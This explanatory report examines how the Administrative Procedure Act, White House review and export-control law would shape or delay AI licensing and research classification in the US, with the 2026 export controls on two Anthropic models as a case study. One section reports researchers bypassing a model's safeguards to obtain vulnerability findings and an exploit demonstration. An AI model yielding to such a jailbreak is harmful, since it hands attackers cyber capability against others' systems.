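# Would Administrative Procedure Delay Licensing of AI Models and Classification of AI Research in the United States?

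## What the proposed schemes are and how a US agency makes binding rules

A US federal agency can impose duties on private companies only if Congress has given it that power by statute. To use the power over a whole industry, the agency usually has to follow the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law that sets how federal agencies make rules and how courts review them. Two proposals for controlling advanced artificial intelligence, licensing of models and classification of research, would have to go through this process. Licensing would require developers to get official approval before training or releasing a powerful model. Classification would either make certain findings secret or sort research into grades of risk, each with its own duties. Even people who favour these measures worry that the models they want to regulate would be replaced before the process was finished.

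### The parts of a licensing regime

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) uses the term "approval regulation" for a scheme in which a company must show that its product is safe before the government lets the company develop or sell it. The paper considers requiring approval at one of three points: before training, before the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that let anyone run a copy), or before the developer opens an API, the interface through which customers use a model that stays on the developer's own servers. One of the paper's precedents is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which issues a construction permit for a reactor and later a separate operating licence. The AI equivalent would be one licence to train a model and another to release it.

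Officials could not enforce a rule that said only that nobody may release a model above a certain capability threshold without a licence. Someone would first have to specify whom the rule binds, what triggers the need for a licence, what an applicant must show, who decides, and what happens after a refusal.

Drafters tend to use one threshold to settle both the coverage and the trigger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a measured quantity with a set value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. The quantity might be training compute, with the threshold at, say, 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations. It might also be money, as in California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed and which set a threshold of $100 million in training cost. A developer can estimate compute and cost before training begins.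 Capability is harder to estimate in advance because nobody can test a model that does not yet exist, so the threshold in the example suits a gate on release much better than a gate on training.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses compute as its example of a proxy that went wrong, and recommends that any legal threshold be open to change, because a metric that works now may not work in a year. It defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks, a definition designed to change as the best systems improve.

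Mark and Scher envisage applicants making their case with extensive testing, threat modelling and analysis. An existing department or a new agency could decide on applications, though Mark and Scher warn that creating a new agency could itself take years. A licensing regime also needs a consequence for developers who go ahead after being refused. This is usually a legal ban backed by penalties, but a government could also use its control over supplies. Under the scheme in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only developers who submit to oversight could train potentially risky frontier systems, and access to the latest AI chips could depend on taking part. Mark and Scher advise regulators to state exactly what a laboratory is entitled to and from when, because the Constitution guarantees fair procedure to anyone from whom the government takes an entitlement.

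### Two meanings of research classification

In its older sense, classifying research means making it secret by law. The precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, first passed in 1946, which created the category "restricted data". This covers all data, except what the government has declassified, on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. For most secrets, an official has to decide that a document is "Confidential", "Secret" or "Top Secret". Restricted data is "born secret", meaning the law applies from the moment the information exists. As Mark and Scher point out, it need not come from the government and can include academic work. It is a crime to pass it on with intent to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage. An AI version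 would apply the same kind of prohibition to, for example, a new training method, whoever had discovered it.

Classification can also mean sorting research into risk tiers, as laboratories do with dangerous microbes under biosafety levels. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) proposes such levels for experiments that deliberately produce deceptive models. A reviewer would score each project on five dimensions, and the worst score would set the project's level. Each level would include all the safeguards of the levels below it. The researcher's intentions would not affect the level, on the ground that a dangerous technique remains transferable whatever its inventor intended. Bloomfield and Berke (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, suggest a similar five-tier scale for the biological data that developers use to train models, with technical restrictions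 for each tier.

A tier system lets a scientist work and publish if she takes the precautions for her tier, whereas a secrecy law stops her from telling others what she has found. An agency could fairly quickly attach risk tiers to the research it funds, because the APA does not require public comment on rules about federal grants. To impose the same tiers on a private company that takes no federal money, the agency would need a statute and a binding rule, as it would for licensing.

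### From statute to rule to individual decision

A binding requirement normally comes about in three stages. First, Congress passes a statute that gives an agency a power and what the Supreme Court calls an "intelligible principle" to guide its use. For the example above, the statute might authorise the Secretary of Commerce to require licences for AI models that could cause mass casualties, and set fines for releasing one without a licence. The wording matters because, under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court requires clear authorisation from Congress for any power of vast economic or political significance. Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI licensing would be such a power.

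The agency then writes the rule. Here it would set the capability threshold, choose the tests, and specify what an application must contain. This would be a substantive rule, meaning one that changes people's rights and obligations, and such rules ordinarily have to go through notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers them, and publishes a final version. Once in force, the rule binds everyone it covers, much as a statute does.

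The last step is the decision on a single case. A developer applies for a licence, and the agency measures the model against the rule and grants or refuses it. Under the APA, this decision is an "order", which is different from a president's executive order. The agency does not have to seek public comment on an order, but it must apply its criteria consistently and have a reasonable basis for finding that a model has failed them.

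There are two separate waits, one for the rule to be made and one for each licence under it, and most of the argument about delay concerns the first. That wait can recur, because an agency that sets the threshold by rule ordinarily needs another round of rulemaking to change it. If the threshold is written into the statute, only Congress can change it. An agency with power to designate models one at a time could adjust within days, but developers would have less warning of which models would be covered, and a court would have less to check the decision against.

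Agencies can also issue guidance, which is quicker to produce than a rule but does not bind in the same way. Guidance states how an agency reads the law or intends to use its powers. The APA exempts it from notice and comment because it creates no new duties. If the Commerce Department issued a memorandum listing the capabilities it considered dangerous, a developer could ignore the list without breaking any law. Much federal work on AI has been nonbinding in this way. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which wrote AI standards under the Biden administration, can set technical standards but cannot enforce them.

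An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials. It can bind private companies only through a power that a statute or the Constitution already gives the president or an agency, and the next president can revoke it immediately. President Biden signed his main order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025.

A voluntary agreement depends on the consent of its signatories. In September 2026, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a set of voluntary standards that includes independent audits (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that in December the six signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to hire external auditors by December 31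 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by January 31, 2027. Setting these deadlines took about two months from the signing, far less time than a rule would take. But a company that missed a deadline would not violate a regulation. Some officials still believe that outside audits and reports to company boards create serious exposure under securities law, according to Curi (2026) in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*. That liability would concern what a company tells its investors and would not amount to a power to stop a release.

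### The position in December 2026

No US federal law requires a licence to train or release an AI model. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a July 2026 Congressional Research Service briefing for legislators, still treats mandatory testing before release as an option Congress might consider. The closest thing to federal review is a voluntary programme under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026.

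Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House invited AI executives to a signing of the order in late May, then cancelled it after objections from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Some officials had spoken of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines. The May draft already ruled that out, but it let developers offer the government up to 90 days with a model, which the June text cut to 30.

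Section 3 of *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gave a group of departments 60 days, until August 1, to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations and a voluntary framework for developers. The process includes a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency designates a model a "covered frontier model". Because the threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, a model that was dangerous only in biology would not meet it. Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The release to partners may come well before release to the public.

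A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Conner (2026) complained in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration still had not published it by mid-October. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what makes a model subject to it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* puts that question first and suggests keeping the detailed tests secret but publishing a compute or capability screen, so that developers know whether to expect a review. The programme is nonetheless in use, and Curi's sources say that reviews run within the Commerce Department have already covered leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

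Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) interprets this as ruling out an FDA for AI, but notes that a mandatory regime would need just such a government benchmark for dangerous capability. The clause is narrower than that interpretation suggests, because it means only that Section 3 creates no licensing power. An agency can still use a power it holds under another law, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one to place an export licence requirement on two Anthropic models.

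Because of that episode, some critics call the programme licensing under another name. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes a de facto preapproval regime, and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The order has two parts of a licensing regime, a trigger and an official who applies it, but it contains no test that a model must pass before release and no penalty for a developer who doesn't take part. Critics argue that the export action served as the penalty by showing every other developer what might happen. This is a plausible account of the pressure on companies, though a developer who declines a review has still broken no legal rule.

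More proposals may follow in the new year from the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force that Trump set up in October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted its charter on October 15, and Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that this started a 120-day window for its work. That window closes on February 12, 2027. The task force has commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, relays a White House account that the first meeting did not take up any new laws or rules. Scott Kupor, one of the vice chairs, told Curi that a fixed regulatory scheme built on today's knowledge would be the worst outcome, though he also thought the group might end up dividing AI regulation among several agencies. The task force's recommendations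 will go to the president and will not bind any company by themselves.

### Three views of the delay

Observers disagree about how much procedure would delay these schemes. Some expect it to take years, because Congress must first grant the power and the agency must then go through drafting, White House review, public comment and probably litigation while the technology keeps advancing. Others say the executive can already act in days, as it did in June 2026, by using export controls and other national security powers that are largely exempt from the APA's procedures. A third group holds that Congress can avoid the delay by writing deadlines and exemptions into the statute that creates the licensing power. Mark and Scher, who think ordinary procedure is far too slow, recommend such exemptions. The legal questions in dispute are whether existing statutes cover the release of a model inside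 the United States, whether the government can make private research secret without a new act, and whether courts would let an agency skip notice and comment. Observers also disagree about how long comparable rules have taken and whether the harm from delay outweighs the benefits of public comment and careful drafting.

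## The view that procedure would take years

People who expect a long delay usually have in mind the ordinary route for a major federal rule. Suppose Congress has passed the licensing statute in the earlier example. No developer needs a licence until the Commerce Department's rule takes effect. The stages with fixed time limits, including two White House reviews, take about 300 days in total if each one uses its full time. The prediction of "years" depends mostly on the time needed to write the rule and answer public comments, which has no limit.

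### Drafting and the first White House review

The department would first need to get the rule onto the Unified Agenda, the government's published list of planned regulations. Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), bars an agency from issuing a rule that is not on the latest agenda, unless a law requires the rule or the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) approves it in writing. This is a small obstacle for a rule that the White House wants.

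Officials would then draft the rule and its economic analysis together. The main instructions are in Executive Order 12866, *Regulatory Planning and Review* (White House, 2025), which President Clinton signed in 1993 and which remains in force with amendments. An agency must identify the problem, compare alternatives, including not regulating, and proceed only if it reasonably concludes that the benefits justify the costs. If the rule may affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, the agency must also quantify the costs and benefits as far as it can. A licensing rule could plausibly reach that threshold by delaying one major product.

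The benefits would be harder to estimate than the costs, because the department would be predicting a kind of disaster that has no precedent. OMB's guidance allows a break-even calculation in such cases. Suppose the rule costs $1 billion a year and the disaster would kill 10,000 people. At $13 million per life, roughly the figure federal agencies use, the loss would be $130 billion. The rule would break even if it cut the yearly chance of the disaster by 1/130, or about 0.8 percentage points. But nobody has data showing whether licensing would cut the chance by that much, a tenth as much or ten times as much, giving opponents an obvious point to challenge.

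Other statutes require further analysis, including two listed in *Justice Denied*, Senate subcommittee testimony by a University of Texas law professor (McGarity 2013). The Regulatory Flexibility Act requires an agency to study any rule with a significant effect on a substantial number of small businesses, and since 1996 courts have been able to review whether it did so. The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act requires a cost-benefit analysis of rules that may cost state and local governments or private companies more than $100 million. Neither act specifies how long the analysis must take, and the same team can do all this work at once. McGarity estimates that the full impact analysis for an important rule takes at least one person-year and can cost over $1 million. Four analysts could in principle complete a person-year of work in three months.

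The draft and its analysis then go to OIRA, the White House office that reviews significant rules, which has 90 calendar days to review them. The OMB director can extend the review once, by up to 30 days, and the agency head can request more time, with no stated limit. OIRA can also waive its review, and the agency may publish the rule if OIRA has not returned it by the deadline. Crews (2026), in *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026*, an annual survey of federal regulation, puts the typical review at about two and a half months, so 90 days is a slightly high estimate for an ordinary rule.

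### Comment, the final rule and the wait before it takes effect

The department would next publish the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Section 553 of the APA, reproduced in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, requires the notice to cite the department's legal authority and give either the rule's terms or a description of the issues. Interested persons can then send in data, views or arguments, but the APA does not say how long they must have. Agencies usually allow 60 days because Executive Order 12866 recommends at least that much "in most cases". In *National Lifeline Association v. FCC* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington held that 30 days is generally the shortest adequate period for a substantial change.

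A licence application is also a "collection of information" under the Paperwork Reduction Act. An agency with a new form normally publishes one notice for 60 days of comment and a second for 30 days while OMB considers the form. If the department put the application requirements in the proposed rule, the rule's notice would also cover the form, and OMB would review the two together. The form would add 90 days only if the department designed it afterwards.

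After the comment period closes, courts expect the department to give a reasoned response to every significant comment, although the text of the APA requires only a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. The department has no deadline for responding. Comments can also force a second round of comments, because courts require a final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, meaning that readers of the proposal could have seen the change coming. Suppose the department proposed a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations and, during the comment period, a model trained with a tenth of that compute turned out to be just as dangerous. The department could probably lower the threshold if its notice had raised the possibility. To replace the compute threshold with a capability test that the notice had never mentioned, it would probably have to publish a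 new proposal and take comments again.

The final version goes back to OIRA for up to another 90 days. The limit falls to 45 if OIRA has already reviewed the same information and the facts have not materially changed since. After several months, the department would find it hard to show that the facts about AI had not materially changed.

After publication, the APA requires at least 30 days before a substantive rule takes effect. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires 60 days for a "major" rule (usually one with an effect of $100 million a year), so that Congress has time to consider overturning it. The 60 days begin when the rule appears in the Federal Register or reaches Congress, whichever is later. The two periods run at the same time, so the total wait for a major rule is 60 days.

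### The sum of the clocks

The table adds up the stages that have fixed time periods, in days, for three cases. The middle column assumes that OIRA uses its full ordinary review period.

| Stage | OIRA waives review, short comment period | Ordinary clocks | Both reviews extended once by 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| First OIRA review | 0 | 90 | 120 |
| Public comment | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Second OIRA review | 0 | 90 | 120 |
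| Wait before effect | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 90 | 300 | 360 |

If the department had a finished draft on January 1, 2027, the rule would take effect on October 28 under the ordinary timelines. The four stages must happen in order, because the department cannot publish the draft before the first review ends or send OIRA a final rule before reading the comments. Most other work can overlap. Staff can design the application form while they draft the rule, discuss the text informally with OIRA before submitting it, and begin answering comments as they arrive.

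White House policy accounts for 240 of the 300 days. The two reviews and the 60-day comment period come from Executive Order 12866, which by its own terms nobody can enforce in court. A president could waive the reviews and accept a shorter comment period. Statutes account for the last 60 days and for a comment period of some reasonable length, which is how the first column reaches 90 days without any exception to notice and comment.

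OIRA has already shown that it can work faster. Epstein Becker Green's *OIRA Memo on Agency Deregulation* describes an October 2025 memo that set presumptive review limits of 28 days for deregulatory actions and 14 days for repeals of rules that are unlawful on their face. A licensing rule would not qualify for either limit because it would add burdens. E&E News' *White House sets new deadlines for Trump's deregulatory agenda* reports that when the memo came out, agencies were missing the administration's own deadlines and courts were repeatedly blocking its proposals. This experience with repeals also gives some support to people who expect delay, because shorter reviews would not have kept courts from blocking the proposals.

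The process would therefore take years only if the stages before and between the reviews were long. Assuming that drafting took a year and answering the comments took six months, the whole process would take about 847 days, or two years and four months. Lawsuits could add further delay. Filing one does not automatically stop a rule from taking effect, but a court can suspend the rule while it hears the case, and a department that loses may have to repeat much of the process.

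### Independent agencies, ten-for-one and national security

Before 2025, Congress could have avoided OIRA review of a licensing rule by assigning it to an independent commission such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025), now requires independent agencies to submit their significant proposed and final rules for review. The only broad exception is for the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. A new AI commission would therefore face the same two reviews as the Commerce Department.

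Executive Order 14192 also requires an agency to identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever it proposes or issues a new one, and to offset the new rule's costs. Klawans (2026), in *The 7 biggest deregulation actions Trump has taken*, described the policy as current in June 2026. The requirement has no waiting period, and officials can look for repeals while they draft the new rule. OMB's *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (Clark, 2025) makes compliance easier still for a large department. All of Commerce counts as one agency, so it could use repeals from its other bureaus, and it can carry over surplus repeals from earlier years. A newly created AI agency would have no old rules to repeal and would have to ask OMB to approve a transfer of credits from another agency.

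The cost offset could be a bigger problem than the number of repeals. If the licensing rule cost $1 billion, the agency would need matching savings or OMB's permission to exceed its yearly allowance.

The order exempts rules about national security, but Clark reads the exemption narrowly. The cost-benefit analysis must show that better security is the rule's primary direct benefit, and, for a binding rule, OIRA must also agree that the agency has "good cause" to skip notice and comment. A licensing rule that went through the ordinary process would therefore probably not qualify, even if it were meant to prevent mass casualties. If the agency faced an emergency or an imminent statutory deadline, it could usually issue the rule first and find the offsets later. The president's chief of staff can also request an exemption for any rule.

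Executive Order 12866 has a different exemption, for rules that pertain to a "military or foreign affairs function". The exemption does not mention national security in general or cover rules on exporting non-defence goods and services. A rule requiring a licence to release a model inside the United States would fit it poorly, although OIRA's administrator can exempt further categories of rules. In practice, the 2025 orders would slow a licensing rule most if the White House were reluctant to have one.

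### Why the stages without deadlines grow

The best-known explanation for long rulemakings is the ossification thesis, which holds that agencies over-prepare because they fear losing in court. E. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), called the hardening of rulemaking "ossification". In *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, McGarity (1992) argued that extra procedures, analyses and outside reviews had made the process so burdensome that agencies were starting to look for ways around it.

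The legal test behind this fear comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, a 1983 Supreme Court case about car safety. A court must set a rule aside if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to be a matter of expertise. Lawyers call this "hard look" review. As McGarity points out, a judge can send a rule back because of a gap in the explanation without saying that the rule is wrong. The agency then has to do more work, and by that time its staff may have moved to other projects.

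An agency cannot know in advance which gap a judge will find. Suppose one unanswered comment has a 2 per cent chance of leading a court to strike down a rule that would take 24 months to redo. The expected loss is about half a month, so the agency could rationally spend up to two weeks on that comment alone. A contested rule can attract hundreds of comments. McGarity describes companies that hire consultants and lawyers to submit "blunderbuss" attacks on every detail, and agencies that reply with explanations hundreds of pages long. In some cases an agency asked for another round of comment on its own summary of the earlier comments.

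Agencies have reason to worry about court challenges. Phillips and Moffa (2026) write that agencies lose challenges to their rules "all the time", citing the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2023 rule on the disclosure of share buybacks, which a federal appeals court struck down after finding that the commission had not properly answered comments or substantiated the benefits. People who want less regulation are also frustrated with the process. The Regulatory Review's *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process* (2025) quotes OIRA's complaint, in an October 2025 memo, of "significant costs associated with the ossification of the regulatory process".

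McGarity's main example is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which sets limits on dangerous substances at work. In its early years it issued standards for asbestos, vinyl chloride, benzene, cotton dust and other hazards. Its output fell sharply as the rulemaking process grew more burdensome in the 1980s and 1990s, and under George W. Bush it issued no major health standard. The example suggests that procedure slowed the agency, but it does not isolate that effect, because an administration that disliked regulation had its own reasons to issue few standards. The lack of major health standards continued under President Obama until the agency proposed a rule on silica dust in 2013, and that is harder to explain by politics alone.

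The ossification thesis had wide support among scholars but little empirical testing before *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012). McGarity replied to critics by confining the claim to "high stakes" rules, accepting that the process works reasonably well for minor rules and even for many with a large economic effect. High stakes rules include those that start a new regulatory programme or could set an expensive precedent for an industry. He also describes them as rules that companies will spend heavily to fight, which makes the claim partly circular, since a rule that companies fight hard is likely to be slow. Even without that last criterion, AI licensing would fall within the narrower claim, because it would start a new programme and set an expensive precedent.

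Ossification would also hinder later changes to the rule, and an AI threshold might need changing within a year. McGarity notes that an agency that has borne the expense of making a rule has every incentive to leave it alone. The EPA must reconsider its main air quality standards every five years, but has rarely finished on time without a lawsuit.

### Why an AI rule might be slower than most

The strongest reason to expect a slow AI rule is that experts do not agree on what the threshold should measure. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal hazard levels, says that AI has no counterpart to the categories for nuclear facilities and no agreed safeguards for each level of risk. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) says that the definition of a frontier model was still unsettled three days before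 the August 1 deadline, even for the voluntary federal programme, which needed no public comment. Part of that programme is classified, so officials may have been closer to agreement than outsiders could see. For a binding rule, the department would have to explain publicly, and to a court, why it chose one number or test over another.

The same proposal would have NIST, the national laboratories and several other agencies publish hazard levels within six months. That may be enough time for a technical standard, but an agency would still have to issue a rule to make the levels binding.

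Staffing could slow the work too. Many of the people who can design a credible test for dangerous capabilities work for companies the rule would cover, and the department would need enough experts of its own to judge those companies' submissions. Its voluntary reviews of leading models have given it some practice. The companies could easily afford the consultants and lawyers McGarity describes. AI tools now make long technical comments easy to produce, but officials can use the same tools to sort and answer them, so the net effect on the timetable is unclear.

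One reply is that only a handful of companies train the most powerful models, so the work should be lighter than for a rule that covers thousands of factories. This is partly right. The department could gather cost figures from a few firms instead of modelling a whole industry. If the threshold were high enough to exclude small businesses, the head of the agency could certify that and skip the detailed analysis under the Regulatory Flexibility Act. Having few companies helps less under the Paperwork Reduction Act. The Act applies only when an agency puts the same questions to ten or more people or firms, but OMB's regulations treat any reporting requirement in a generally applicable rule as meeting that number.

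The number of regulated firms also does not limit the number of commenters. The APA lets any "interested persons" comment, and customers, cloud providers, academics, civil liberties groups and developers of open-weight models would all have views on a federal licence for AI. If the leading developers supported the rule, the department might receive fewer hostile comments and be less likely to be sued, but a single company with enough at stake could still sue.

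## The view that the executive can already act in days

The 300 days of waiting in the earlier example apply to a rule made under the APA. People who think the executive can move much faster point to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Under that act, the Commerce Department requires licences to send sensitive goods, software and technology abroad or to foreign nationals, and Congress exempted this licensing from most of the APA. On June 12, 2026, the department used the act to impose a licence requirement on two AI models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. By the end of that night, no customer anywhere could use either model.

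### The exemption and the is-informed letter

*Administrative procedure* (2024), 50 U.S.C. 4821, exempts the Commerce Department's work under the act from sections 551, 553 to 559 and 701 to 706 of title 5. Section 553 requires notice and comment and the 30-day wait. Sections 701 to 706 let people challenge an agency in court under the APA and contain the test applied in *State Farm*. Commerce therefore does not need a proposal or comment period, and it has much less reason to fear losing in court, a fear that McGarity blames for slow rulemaking.

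Some checks remain. The exemption's two exceptions both concern penalties, so the department must still offer a hearing before it fines a company. A company can also argue in court that the department has violated the Constitution or gone beyond the statute. The president must notify two congressional committees before amending the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the detailed rules made under the act, though the section sets no minimum period of notice. The Congressional Review Act still applies because it is in a part of title 5 that the exemption does not list. White House review of significant rules also still applies, unless the White House waives it.

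Commerce can act faster still by sending a single company an "is-informed" letter. Under the EAR, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use such a letter to require a licence for a named item or transaction. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The letters are private, but BIS has often followed them with a public rule.

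A letter also requires much less drafting than a licensing rule, because officials only have to name the model instead of agreeing on a threshold for the whole industry.

### Why an export licence can control a release

Export licensing can also restrict activity inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule, which treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person in the country as an export to that person's home country. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, such as a Canadian engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa.

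Suppose a developer runs a model on its own servers for 100 million users, and BIS informs it that no foreign person may use the model without a licence. The developer may still serve Americans, but it has to know which users are American, and an email address and a credit card do not establish citizenship. Business customers are harder to screen because they build models into their own products. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to clients, warns that a foreign employee might reach a controlled model indirectly, through a sales platform, a coding tool or an autonomous agent. A developer that cannot sort its users can comply only by switching the model off for everybody until it gets a licence, so the export licence becomes, in effect, a licence to release the model.

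The effect depends on the developer being unable to check its customers' nationality. If the developer verified citizenship at sign-up, it could keep selling the model to Americans whatever BIS decided about foreigners. It would still lose its foreign customers, and its foreign staff could not work on the model. An export control is also a poor substitute for a licence to train, because a team of US citizens could train a model and use it internally without exporting anything.

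### The June 2026 controls on Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards against dangerous uses. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Their report reached the government.

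At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to apply for an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any foreign person wherever located (News Times 2026, carrying Bloomberg's report). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all users that night. Its older models stayed available.

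The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One was an ECRA provision on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other was an EAR provision for items at risk of diversion to the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. He did not explain in the letter why these two models posed such a risk.

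Officials and their allies gave their explanation over the next few days. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the account of David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown officials a "jailbreak", a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards, that made Fable 5 usable as a cyber weapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls when Anthropic refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A different explanation, from a single source, was that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody in government had raised this with it (Hoefer, 2026,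 *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*).

Anthropic complied but disputed the facts. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, described the technique as narrow and the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases by every leading developer. It later reported that every model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

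If those tests are right, the shutdown did little to hinder attackers, who could have got the same help elsewhere. But the tests do not show that officials were wrong to act on June 12, because the government had just learned that the safeguards on a very capable model could be bypassed and could not yet know whether a variation on the technique would give attackers more dangerous help.

Pressure on the department grew during the talks. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve sets of questions about the action. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside.

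Lutnick relaxed the requirement in a second letter on June 26. He allowed organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Fable 5, the model the public had been using, stayed offline. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that the list had more than 100 US companies and government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

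On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models in a third letter, which Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes. The controls had lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 went back on sale on July 1.

Anthropic made one technical change in return. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which by its own figures blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The cost is that the classifier also stops more harmless coding requests. The company published four broader undertakings as well:

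- It would give government evaluators earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before broad release.
- It would notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It would supply staff and computing power for joint research on AI security.
- It would work towards a shared, voluntary standard for testing and security across the industry.

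Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026). The first undertaking resembles part of a licensing regime, since officials get to examine a model before the public does. But neither Lutnick nor Anthropic published a test that future models would have to pass, and another developer could not tell from the terms what would keep its own model on sale.

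### Two export rules issued without prior comment

BIS has also used the exemption to make rules for everyone, whereas a letter binds only one company. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule as an interim final rule, which an agency adopts before taking comments. The rule required licences to export advanced chips anywhere in the world. It also added an entry to the control list, 4E091, for the weights of some closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private). According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, exporters had to comply with most of the rule from May 15, 2025, which was also the deadline for comments. The remaining duties were to start on January 15, 2026.

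On May 13, 2025, two days before the rule's main compliance date, BIS announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) describes how exporters were then unsure whether an older restriction on chips for Chinese-owned companies still applied, because BIS had moved it into a section that the new rule rewrote. On May 31, 2026, more than a year after the announcement, BIS confirmed that the restriction still applied. Earlier that month, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found that the announcement of non-enforcement was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act and could not formally take effect until BIS sent it to Congress. The finding had little practical effect, because the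 office cannot make BIS enforce a rule.

On November 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its next major AI rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, again as an interim final rule. It deals with Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries' data centres instead of buying them. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

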